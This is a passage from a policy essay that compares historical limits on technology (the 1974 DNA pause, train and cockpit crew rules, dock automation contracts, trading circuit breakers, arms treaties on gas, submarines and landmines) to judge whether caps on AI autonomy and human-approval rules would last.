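Biologists halted part of their own field in 1974. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some feared making a bacterium that could spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. In July Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they had assessed the risks. Western laboratories seem to have complied. Soviet scientists reportedly carried on with recombinant DNA work while their government was setting up a secret biological weapons programme.

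The pause lasted about seven months. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and to keep a few experiments off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into official guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. By 1978 the company Genentech and its academic partners had made human insulin in bacteria.

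*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses this history to argue that controls need not sacrifice progress, and quotes Berg's recollection that 33 years of experiments had passed without a reported hazard to public health. This is good evidence for conditional rules but much weaker evidence about whether a halt can last, because the scientists who asked for this one meant it to be short and lifted it before anybody had a product to sell.

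The United States paused funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year. In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each risky proposal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension until officials had written a stricter policy.

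A funding pause is easy to enforce, because the government only has to stop paying, but it does not apply to private or foreign laboratories. The government also gave up little, while the researchers, who had not made the decision, lost grants and publications.

The limits on heritable gene editing, which alters an embryo so that its descendants inherit the change, have more legal force. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those 75 allowed exceptions. Despite such limits, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used edited embryos to start pregnancies, and he announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and Chinese authorities confirmed that a third edited baby had been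 born from his work.

The temptation to use heritable gene editing has been modest so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead, but it may be growing. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, and later that year the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. The bans cover only this use of gene editing, and researchers have kept improving the underlying technique quickly for treating living patients.

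### Technologies that nobody pursued

Treaties and formal pauses are only part of the record. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, and cautions that many need much more analysis. Examples in the Verfassungsblog essay include Edward Teller's proposal for a 10-gigaton bomb, weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, a Soviet computer network, French hovertrains, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered.

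One objection is that many of these projects failed on their merits, so governments that dropped them were not showing restraint. Project West Ford, which put a belt of copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals, worked in 1963, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Nuclear-powered aircraft were heavy and expensive as well as dangerous.

Maas accepts this for some cases, but in a few others the main reasons seem to have been the risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Maas concludes that states have held back more often than one would expect from their rational interests. Cost and danger are also hard to separate. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, after running its reactor on the ground, partly because ballistic missiles were cheaper. Another reason was that its exhaust would have been radioactive, which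 helped make the missile impractical because there was no good place to test it in flight.

Russia has since developed such a missile and said that it flew 14,000 kilometres in October 2025, so the idea was not simply unworkable. But the restraint lasted only until a government had a use for the weapon. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented it as a way past the missile defences that the United States built after leaving the ABM Treaty.

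The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test, which deals with part of the objection. A "resisted technological temptation", as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines it, is a case in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes weapons that a state dropped because they endangered its own troops. The group has investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what each cost:

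- Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments.
- Some countries' resistance to nuclear power costs $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers could have brought Covid-19 vaccines sooner, saving $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

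It is unclear who would have received these very large sums. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Most of the gain from getting vaccines sooner, for example, would have gone to the public, not Pfizer, so the real temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create.

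These limits also lasted partly because regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. In the same analysis, AI Impacts finds that limits on deployment slowed development as well. Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest around 1970 cut the number of new plants and so the chance to learn from them. If AI developers learn as much from watching agents at work, a cap on autonomy would also slow capability growth. AI Impacts is unsure that this applies to AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems with little deployment.

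### One product or a whole field

Most of these cases involve giving up one product while keeping close substitutes. Navies that stopped building battleships built carriers, and the United States dropped its nuclear-powered missile because it had other missiles. Halting a whole field is harder because it closes off the substitutes too, including some nobody has thought of yet. There are few examples of this. The 1974 pause covered only some experiments, and even opposition to cooling the planet has blocked field tests more effectively than it has blocked papers and computer models.

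A general halt to AI progress would resemble halting a whole field. The same models write software, analyse images and control drones, so a government that gave them up would have no comparable substitute. AI Impacts also doubts that a taboo among researchers, like the one that held back work on cooling the planet, would work in AI, where so many people have already invested their careers.

Supporters of a halt can reply that they want to stop only the most capable future systems and would let people keep the models they have. That looks more like the battleship treaty, especially if the rule applies to very large training runs, which are expensive, slow and visible. But developers could then seek progress through better algorithms or many smaller runs, as navies turned to carriers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed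 treaty, warns that new algorithms can bring rapid advances and that other approaches to AI might catch up with machine learning. It would forbid research into making chips that inspectors could not track, and it cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists will accept prohibitions on research. The scientists at Asilomar, though, gave up only a handful of experiments in a field they were about to reopen. A halt that began with large training runs and had to expand to algorithms and chip design would end up restricting most of a field.

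## Civilian work: rules that keep a person at the controls

Firms profit from removing people more than armies do, so rules on civilian machines may be a better guide than military rules to how firms will treat AI agents. In several industries, a law or contract kept a worker in place when the employer could have saved the wage by using a machine. Few of these rules strictly cap autonomy, because most require a person to be present but not to approve anything. They still show whether firms will keep paying people they think they don't need.

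### Flag carriers and lift operators

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate a self-propelled vehicle on a public road. One of them had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warning riders and helping with frightened horses. The vehicles were heavy steam engines, and horse owners and coach and railway operators had the most to gain from restricting them. The crew requirement added wages, and having someone walk ahead held every vehicle to walking pace, which removed much of the benefit of owning one.

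Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, and in 1896 it stopped requiring a person to walk ahead of vehicles under three tons. The rule lasted 31 years, but for nearly all that time Britain had no light motor vehicles for it to hold back. The first petrol cars arrived in about 1895, and their wealthy owners got the law changed the following year.

Lift operators kept their jobs mostly through habit and union contracts. Push-button lifts were on sale by the 1890s, but they suited small buildings, and a skilled operator could move more people in a tall office block. Many passengers also distrusted a lift with nobody in charge. In September 1945 about 15,000 operators, porters and other building workers in New York went on strike and kept much of the city from its offices for several days.

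Five years later the manufacturer Otis installed a system in Dallas that could run a group of lifts without operators. American landlords converted their buildings over the next two decades or so, which saved them an operator's wage per lift per shift. Unions delayed the change in places, but automatic lifts proved safe, so the unions had no accidents to cite. The economist James Bessen traced the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only lift operator had disappeared mainly because of automation.

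### Freight trains

American railway unions have kept people on trains for longer, though crews have shrunk. Firemen tended the boilers of steam engines. A 1937 agreement kept them on most diesel locomotives, which have no boiler to tend, and the unions argued that a second person could watch the track. When a national strike threatened in 1963, Congress imposed arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railroads eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard work.

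Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11 August 2026). The engineer drives the train, and the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some railroads have wanted to drop the conductor as well.

In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew ran away and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The engineer had parked it for the night with too few hand brakes set. The disaster led regulators to examine crew size, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and it also tried to override state laws on crew size. A court struck down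 that decision in 2021, and by 2024 at least 11 states had passed two-person laws, according to an article by TTD, the transport arm of the AFL-CIO union federation.

In April 2024 the FRA's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* set a national minimum of two crew members per train, with exceptions. Smaller railroads can start running one-person trains by notifying the agency and taking extra precautions, as long as the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads have to show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

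The railroads sued, arguing that the FRA had no data showing one-person crews to be more dangerous and had ignored what they would pay in wages. The Eleventh Circuit replied that major accidents are rare, so an agency that waited for statistics would have to let more crashes happen first. It accepted the FRA's other reasons for caution: some trains are now nearly three miles long, the rate of human-error accidents rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022, and the automatic collision-prevention system sometimes fails and cannot do all of a conductor's job. The court gave the predicted wage costs less weight partly because the FRA might still approve one-person crews, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains.

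The vote was two to one. Critics have a reasonable complaint about the evidence. In *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, the National Taxpayers Union says that one-person crews have operated safely and that Congress had declined to set a minimum. The data on one-person crews have not settled the argument, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. In 2019 the FRA wanted proof that one-person crews were less safe than larger ones, but since 2024 it has wanted proof that they are as safe.

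The rule has also survived a change of president. The Biden administration wrote it, and the Trump administration defended it in court. The engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for doing so.

### Ports

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won their protection by contract. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them went on strike for three days. They returned after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the truce depended on settling automation by 15 January, Fortune (2025) reported. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), had refused even semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, backed the union.

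The two sides compromised. According to the union's account in Supply Chain Dive, the contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction", for its duration. Ports got more freedom to introduce other new technology but must hire workers when they do, a person familiar with the talks told Fortune. Nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved the deal.

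The union's president valued the whole contract at up to $35 billion, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. It isn't known how much of that was in exchange for the limits on automation, since the dockworkers were also striking over wages. The higher wages also give employers more reason to automate. Under USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, the top basic wage was $39 an hour before the deal, has been $54 since October 2026 and will reach $63 in October 2029. The contract expires a year later, so employers will renegotiate the limits on automation when they have the most to gain from lifting them.

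West Coast dockworkers had similar bargaining power, but in 1960 their union let employers mechanise in return for about $5 million a year and protection against layoffs, and in 2008 it accepted automated terminals. S&P Global reported the ILA's claim that automation eliminated some 600 jobs at terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. A union that can keep people at work can also give up that power in return for money or job protection, and its members may be better off if it does.

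### Airliners

Some early airliners carried five people in the cockpit. Better equipment replaced the radio operator and then the navigator. In the 1980s, airlines began flying new jets without a flight engineer, after an American presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly them safely. The main pilots' union had wanted a crew of three.

European rules now require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *eMCO-SiPO D-9 Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*). Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European regulator, EASA, to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Travel Tomorrow reported that such flights could begin as soon as 2027 or 2028.

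EASA had the idea studied first. Rutten and colleagues drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in Airbus simulators, and found several tasks for which a second pilot has no good substitute:

- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated in about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation. Sensors are not yet accurate enough to match this.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for as long as 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, both pilots have 15 to 30 seconds to put on their oxygen masks.
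- In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. Nobody corrected it until the other pilot came back.

EASA concluded that equal safety with fewer than two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in current cockpits. It now wants manufacturers to prove any new technology on two-pilot flights before it considers flights with fewer. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that no decision is likely until the end of the decade. Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* suggests that Airbus's main automation project may stay at the research stage for years. Meanwhile, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that EASA is preparing requirements for AI in the cockpit.

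The two-pilot rule looks like one of the firmest civilian precedents, but airlines have had less reason to abandon it than its age suggests. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of their planned systems, so the study mainly shows that today's cockpits can't replace the second pilot. Rutten and colleagues also expected no economic benefit from the change unless regulators let pilots work longer shifts. Until then, an airline would have to pay for new equipment and training but would still need as many pilots on a long flight. The rule will face a stronger test if the technology works and regulators loosen the limits on working hours.

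In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign against proposals for smaller crews. The federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes the head of an American flight attendants' union, who calls the proposals "cost-cutting dressed up as progress".

American regulators have recently restored the requirement for a second pilot on some private jets. For about 40 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citations alone under an exemption that covered roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It withdrew the exemption in September 2026 after finding "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The FAA could do this because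 it licenses both the pilots and the aircraft. But if noncompliance had become widespread before the FAA acted, its checks on the training had been weak.

### Driverless taxis and lorries

Lorry drivers have had less success. Their pay and benefits make up roughly 40% of the cost of running a lorry in the United States, a far larger share than a conductor's wage on a three-mile train. The Teamsters union backed a California bill to require a trained person in every self-driving vehicle over 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed it by large majorities in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying state regulators already had the powers they needed. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In 2025 the state's motor vehicle department, which had kept heavy lorries out of its self-driving programme, proposed to let them in.

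Texas had no such requirement, and in May 2025 Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat because Paccar, the lorry's manufacturer, asked for one, citing prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said that the observer would not drive and that the system did not need one. Paccar had its own reputation to protect, and its request put a person back in the cab, which the Teamsters had failed to get Newsom to require. The request covered only Paccar's own lorries.

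A serious accident did not bring drivers back to taxis either. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. But the state treated the accident as one company's failure and didn't require other companies to employ drivers. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, went on expanding.

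New York has been more resistant to driverless taxis. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow them to operate commercially outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and transport unions had opposed it. Resistance to automation is easier to sustain for taxis than for factories, because local taxi service can't move to another state.

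### Share trading

Share trading can move elsewhere, and its regulators let machines act alone. For most of the New York Stock Exchange's history, human specialists on the trading floor matched buyers with sellers and quoted prices. Electronic rivals were faster, and in 2005 American regulators adopted rules that protected a quoted price from being bypassed only if a computer could trade on it immediately. The exchange automated most of its trading soon afterwards, but its share of trading in the companies it listed still fell from about 79% in January 2005 to about 25% in October 2009.

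Most limits on the machines followed failures. After the crash of October 1987, exchanges agreed to halt all trading when prices fell far enough. Under the current rules, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 index stops the market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes it for the day. In May 2010 automated selling helped drive the Dow Jones index down nearly 1,000 points before it recovered within minutes, and regulators added five-minute pauses for individual shares. That November they required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange, and to block any that exceeded a preset financial limit or looked like mistakes.

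These checks were already required when Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, nearly collapsed on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new software to seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders set off the old program, which no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading.

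In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short $3.15 billion more. It lost more than $460 million. The system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as warnings and nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers repeat the error.

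Knight survived the week only because investors put in $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the 2010 rule. Knight had no automatic check that compared its total exposure with its capital, so nothing stopped the orders when the firm could no longer afford them.

Regulators' rules limit how much a trading program can risk and sometimes stop the market so that people can think, but they don't require a person to approve trades. Someone who approved one of Knight's trades every second, day and night, would have needed 46 days to get through them. The rules are closer to keeping a human on the loop, except that another machine intervenes first.

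### What AI agents in offices would lack

| Work | Organised workers | Safety regulator with power over staffing | Disasters the public can see | Can the work easily move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight trains | Strong | Yes | Yes | No |
| East Coast ports | Very strong | No | Few | Only partly |
| Airliners | Strong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driverless taxis and lorries | Mixed | Yes, in some states | Yes | No |
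| Share trading | Weak | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Office work by AI agents | Mostly weak | Only in licensed professions | Rarely | Often |

Organised labour seems to matter most in keeping a person at the controls. The dockworkers had neither a safety regulator nor a famous accident to help their case, but they could close every major port from Maine to Texas. Regulators without strong union support have done less, as Cruise's accident shows. But the pattern rests on a handful of cases, and unions also failed to save the jobs of firemen, flight engineers and lift operators once a machine could do most of the work and an arbitrator, a task force or a landlord was free to decide that the worker was no longer needed.

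Liability does not distinguish the rules that lasted from those that failed. Railroads and airlines pay for their accidents, but Knight also bore nearly all of its own loss, and it had still automated its trading. A firm that is liable for mistakes has reason to prevent them by the cheapest method, which may be another program rather than a person.

Most office workers have little of the dockworkers' power. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and in finance the figure is closer to 1%. Hollywood's screenwriters are an exception. After a 148-day strike in 2023, they won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, though it does not forbid studios from using AI themselves.

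Licensing rules cover a wider range of work. An auditor signs a company's accounts and a lawyer signs a court filing, and each can lose a licence for signing something false. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Rules like these could keep people involved in law, medicine and accounting for a long time, but they require a signature without limiting how many documents one person may sign in a day. A firm could have one accountant sign the work of a hundred agents and control it in name only. Customer service, bookkeeping and most programming need no licence, although laws on automated decisions about people cover some of this work.

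Visible disasters are also less likely in an office. An agent that wrongly rejects insurance claims harms people one at a time, and many of them will never learn why. Where workers have little bargaining power and customers can take their business elsewhere, the closest precedent is probably share trading. Firms would let an agent make the decision but limit how much it can spend or how fast it can act.

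## Treaty records compared: bans on use and bans on possession

Arms treaties are a hard test of whether a limit will hold, because nobody can reliably punish a great power in the middle of a war the way a regulator can fine a trading firm that breaks a rule. There have been enough treaties to compare types of limit. Governments have mostly kept possession bans and absolute use bans, and have mostly broken rules that allowed a weapon under certain conditions. An autonomy cap is usually a conditional rule, so this record weakens the case that limits on decisions are firmer than limits on capability.

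### Counting the treaties

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu prohibitions on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. For each, they give the type of rule, the motive and a short verdict. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, and they accept that almost no agreement has a perfect record. They don't state a rule for choosing cases.

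Sorting their verdicts by type gives these totals:

| Type of rule | Attempts | Held | Partly held | Failed or did not last | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute use ban | 16 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Conditional use rule | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Possession ban by treaty | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bans on use that failed were the medieval popes' ban on crossbows, the 1899 ban on gas shells, a temporary ban on dropping weapons from balloons, and a 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities. An 1868 ban on small exploding bullets partly succeeded. Armies now fire many small explosive rounds that its text forbids, but they rarely use bullets meant to explode inside a person.

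The conditional rules covered submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons, and the result for incendiaries was mixed. The possession ban that collapsed was the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended in 2019 after years of Russian violations. The other 19 entries are mostly limits on deployment, numbers, tests or exports, along with a few royal orders and unwritten understandings.

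These totals are small enough for chance to matter. Of the 16 use rules with a known outcome, eight held. Even if the type of rule made no difference, there would be about a one in ten chance that none of the three conditional rules held.

The result also depends on how one case is classified. Scharre and Lamberth's table lists the 1907 bombing rule as a ban, but their text treats it as conditional because it allowed air forces to bomb defended cities. If it counts as conditional, absolute bans held in eight of 12 cases and conditional rules in none of four, and the odds of a result this lopsided arising by chance fall to about one in 26. Neither figure is very reliable, because the cases aren't independent. The two world wars decided several of them, and governments often built later bans on earlier ones.

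A more serious problem is that governments will ban a weapon outright if they hardly need it, but insist on conditions if they do need it. Conditional rules may therefore fail because they cover the most useful weapons, rather than because conditions are hard to keep. Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit, and say that many successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. Comparing individual histories helps to separate the two explanations.

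### Gas and germs

The 1899 declaration forbade projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany argued that the declaration did not cover canisters. Britain copied the method within months, and both sides then moved on to gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

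The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but let governments keep them. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons, so in practice they were promising not to use them first. By the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used any on the battlefield, while Japan used gas against China, which had none.

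This restraint was a sacrifice to some extent, because Britain and the United States both saw some value in gas. If Germany invaded, Britain planned to use it on ports that the invaders had occupied, where dockworkers would have no protective gear. American planners considered it for an invasion of Japan. But each side expected retaliation, and experience had taught them that gas would make the war worse without winning it. Scharre and Lamberth think the protocol helped by giving everyone the same limit to observe, but they think fear of retaliation mattered more. Later violations fit that explanation. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. Both governments had joined the protocol, and neither had much reason to fear being gassed in return.

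The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added a ban on possession, with inspectors to check compliance. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. In 2024 the treaty's inspectorate found riot-control gas, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from a Ukrainian trench. Still, a government that has destroyed its stocks cannot use them on impulse early in a war.

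The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned possession, but it had no inspectors. The United States had already given up its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a huge new programme, which continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the true cause was not officially acknowledged until 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved.

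Scharre and Lamberth rate this convention as generally successful with some exceptions. That is generous, since the Soviet Union, one of its two most powerful members, broke it on an enormous scale for about 20 years. A stricter judge would count it as a failure for that period, which would reduce the successful possession bans from five of six to four. Yet there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union used these weapons in war after 1972. It seems to have kept the older ban on use while breaking the ban on possession, which it could do without other countries seeing.

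### Submarines and bombers

Governments never agreed to ban submarines. Russia suggested it in 1899 and Britain proposed it at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but other states wanted to keep them. Instead, states applied the same rules to submarines as to surface warships. Either could sink an enemy merchant ship only after giving a warning and making sure the crew were safe. The London Protocol of 1936 repeated this requirement for submarines.

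To follow these rules, a submarine had to surface and give a warning, giving up concealment, its main advantage. Even a lightly armed merchant ship could then sink it, and it had no room for rescued sailors. German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at the start of the First World War. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, while insisting that the ships were still civilian. Germany declared a war zone around Britain in February 1915, held back for a time after American protests, and in January 1917 ordered its submarines to sink ships without restriction.

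The 1936 version did no better. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules, but within weeks Germany allowed exceptions for ships that sailed without lights or used their radios when stopped. The United States didn't try to follow the rules, and hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor its navy ordered the fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". At Nuremberg, the judges declined to base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the American navy had fought the same way.

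In the same war, many governments kept the absolute ban on gas but broke the conditional rule on submarines. The usefulness of the weapons is enough to explain the difference, because submarines could starve an island of supplies and gas could do nothing comparable.

Bombing is a better comparison. Scharre and Lamberth argue that attacks on cities were widely hated and, like gas, did not bring victory quickly. Britain and Germany each had reason to avoid them, and in 1939 both promised to. The rule they tried to follow allowed bombing military targets but not civilians, although factories and railways stood in the middle of towns and bombers often missed by miles. On 24 August 1940, German aircraft lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and both sides abandoned their restraint.

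Armies cannot easily release gas by accident, whereas bombers can fly off course and hit the wrong target. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, thought "no gas" worked because it was simple enough for enemies to settle on without talking, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. This is the best evidence that conditions themselves weaken a rule, but it isn't conclusive, because air forces had built fleets of bombers and expected far more from bombing than they got.

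### Landmines

Landmines are the one weapon for which governments tried a conditional rule first and an absolute ban later. A 1980 protocol allowed mines but restricted them near towns, unless a military objective was nearby or signs and fences warned civilians. Many armies ignored it, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. Scharre and Lamberth use an estimate of more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. Governments tightened the protocol in 1996 but still allowed anti-personnel mines.

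Campaigners and sympathetic governments then left the talks, which required consensus, and wrote their own treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. By 2022 it had 164 members, and states had removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals. China, Russia and the United States never joined.

People have drawn opposite lessons from this. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* points out that weaker agreements came before each of the six humanitarian treaties it studied, so a disappointing conditional rule may be a step towards a ban. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, prefers the 1996 protocol as a model for autonomous weapons, arguing that regulation would be more likely than a ban to make them comply with international law.

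The Mine Ban Treaty is unusual among weapons bans because its definition depends partly on who sets off the explosion. It covers mines designed to be "exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine that a soldier watches and fires by remote control falls outside that definition, so an army can still place such mines in front of its trenches. The treaty is therefore partly a cap on autonomy, written as an absolute ban. The cap doesn't cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles, so it protects people on foot but not people in vehicles.

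In the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, by contrast, governments accepted more machine targeting because they expected it to harm fewer civilians. The treaty bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions but exempts some that carry fewer than ten, provided that each submunition can detect and attack a single target and will disable itself if it fails to explode. Australia made sure that the exemption covered an artillery shell it wanted to keep, which releases two submunitions that search for tanks.

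The mine ban has recently lost members where mines are most useful. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which Russia had invaded and heavily mined, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Finland and Ukraine had hinted at leaving as early as 2014.

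Most of the remaining members face no threat of invasion, so they give up little by complying. The five that left had kept the ban while relations with Russia worsened, and they followed the exit procedure instead of cheating, but they left once they thought the ban endangered them. The treaty had always permitted mines fired by soldiers, but someone has to watch those mines day and night, and Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long. Mines that need no operator save labour, and a firm would want an AI agent that needs no approval for the same reason.

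### Who is able to break the rule

Compliance with treaties varies a lot between wars, which one-line verdicts obscure. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, measured it more systematically, using historians' accounts to score how badly and how often each country broke the rules against each enemy. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, report that the study covered 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Of the 947 scores based on evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% effectively none.

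Countries complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians. Morrow explains that some rules are easier for individuals to break. A soldier can use gas only if commanders hand it out, while anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Compliance with rules that a pilot or a ship's captain could break fell in between. Breaches by individuals also confuse the enemy, who cannot tell a crime or a mistake from a change of policy and may retaliate either way, as Britain did after the stray bombs on London.

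Two details of the scoring weaken this ranking. First, Morrow left countries without air forces out of the figures on bombing, but counted countries without gas as complying with the gas rules, on the assumption that they could have made some. The good record on gas therefore includes wars in which nobody was able to break the rule. Second, the scores are averages over dozens of wars, which give little weight to the two world wars, when the temptation to break the rules was greatest. Conduct at sea ranks third of the eight issues even though the submarine rules collapsed in both.

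The findings on reciprocity are firmer. In more than 90% of cases, the two sides' compliance differed by no more than one level on the four-level scale. Retaliation was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Apart from this effect, ratification improved the conduct of democracies but made little difference to other governments. Morrow found only seven cases in which a country chose to keep treating enemy wounded well while the enemy frequently and seriously broke the same rule. *Order within Anarchy*, the book based on this research, adds that violations tend to come early in a war, as they did at sea in 1939.

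A rule that people must approve an AI system's actions is easy for individuals to break. Any operator can approve a list of targets or payments without reading it, and a supervisor in a hurry can tell a whole shift to do the same. Only a few people could break a ban on connecting an AI system to nuclear launch controls. Morrow's results suggest that this ban would hold better, but only if those few people want to keep it. When individuals were responsible for violations, about two-thirds of the scores showed high compliance, but when violations were state policy, close to three-fifths fell into the two worst levels. A firm that dismisses its reviewers to save money is likewise breaking the approval rule as a matter of policy.

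### What makes a weapon easy to ban

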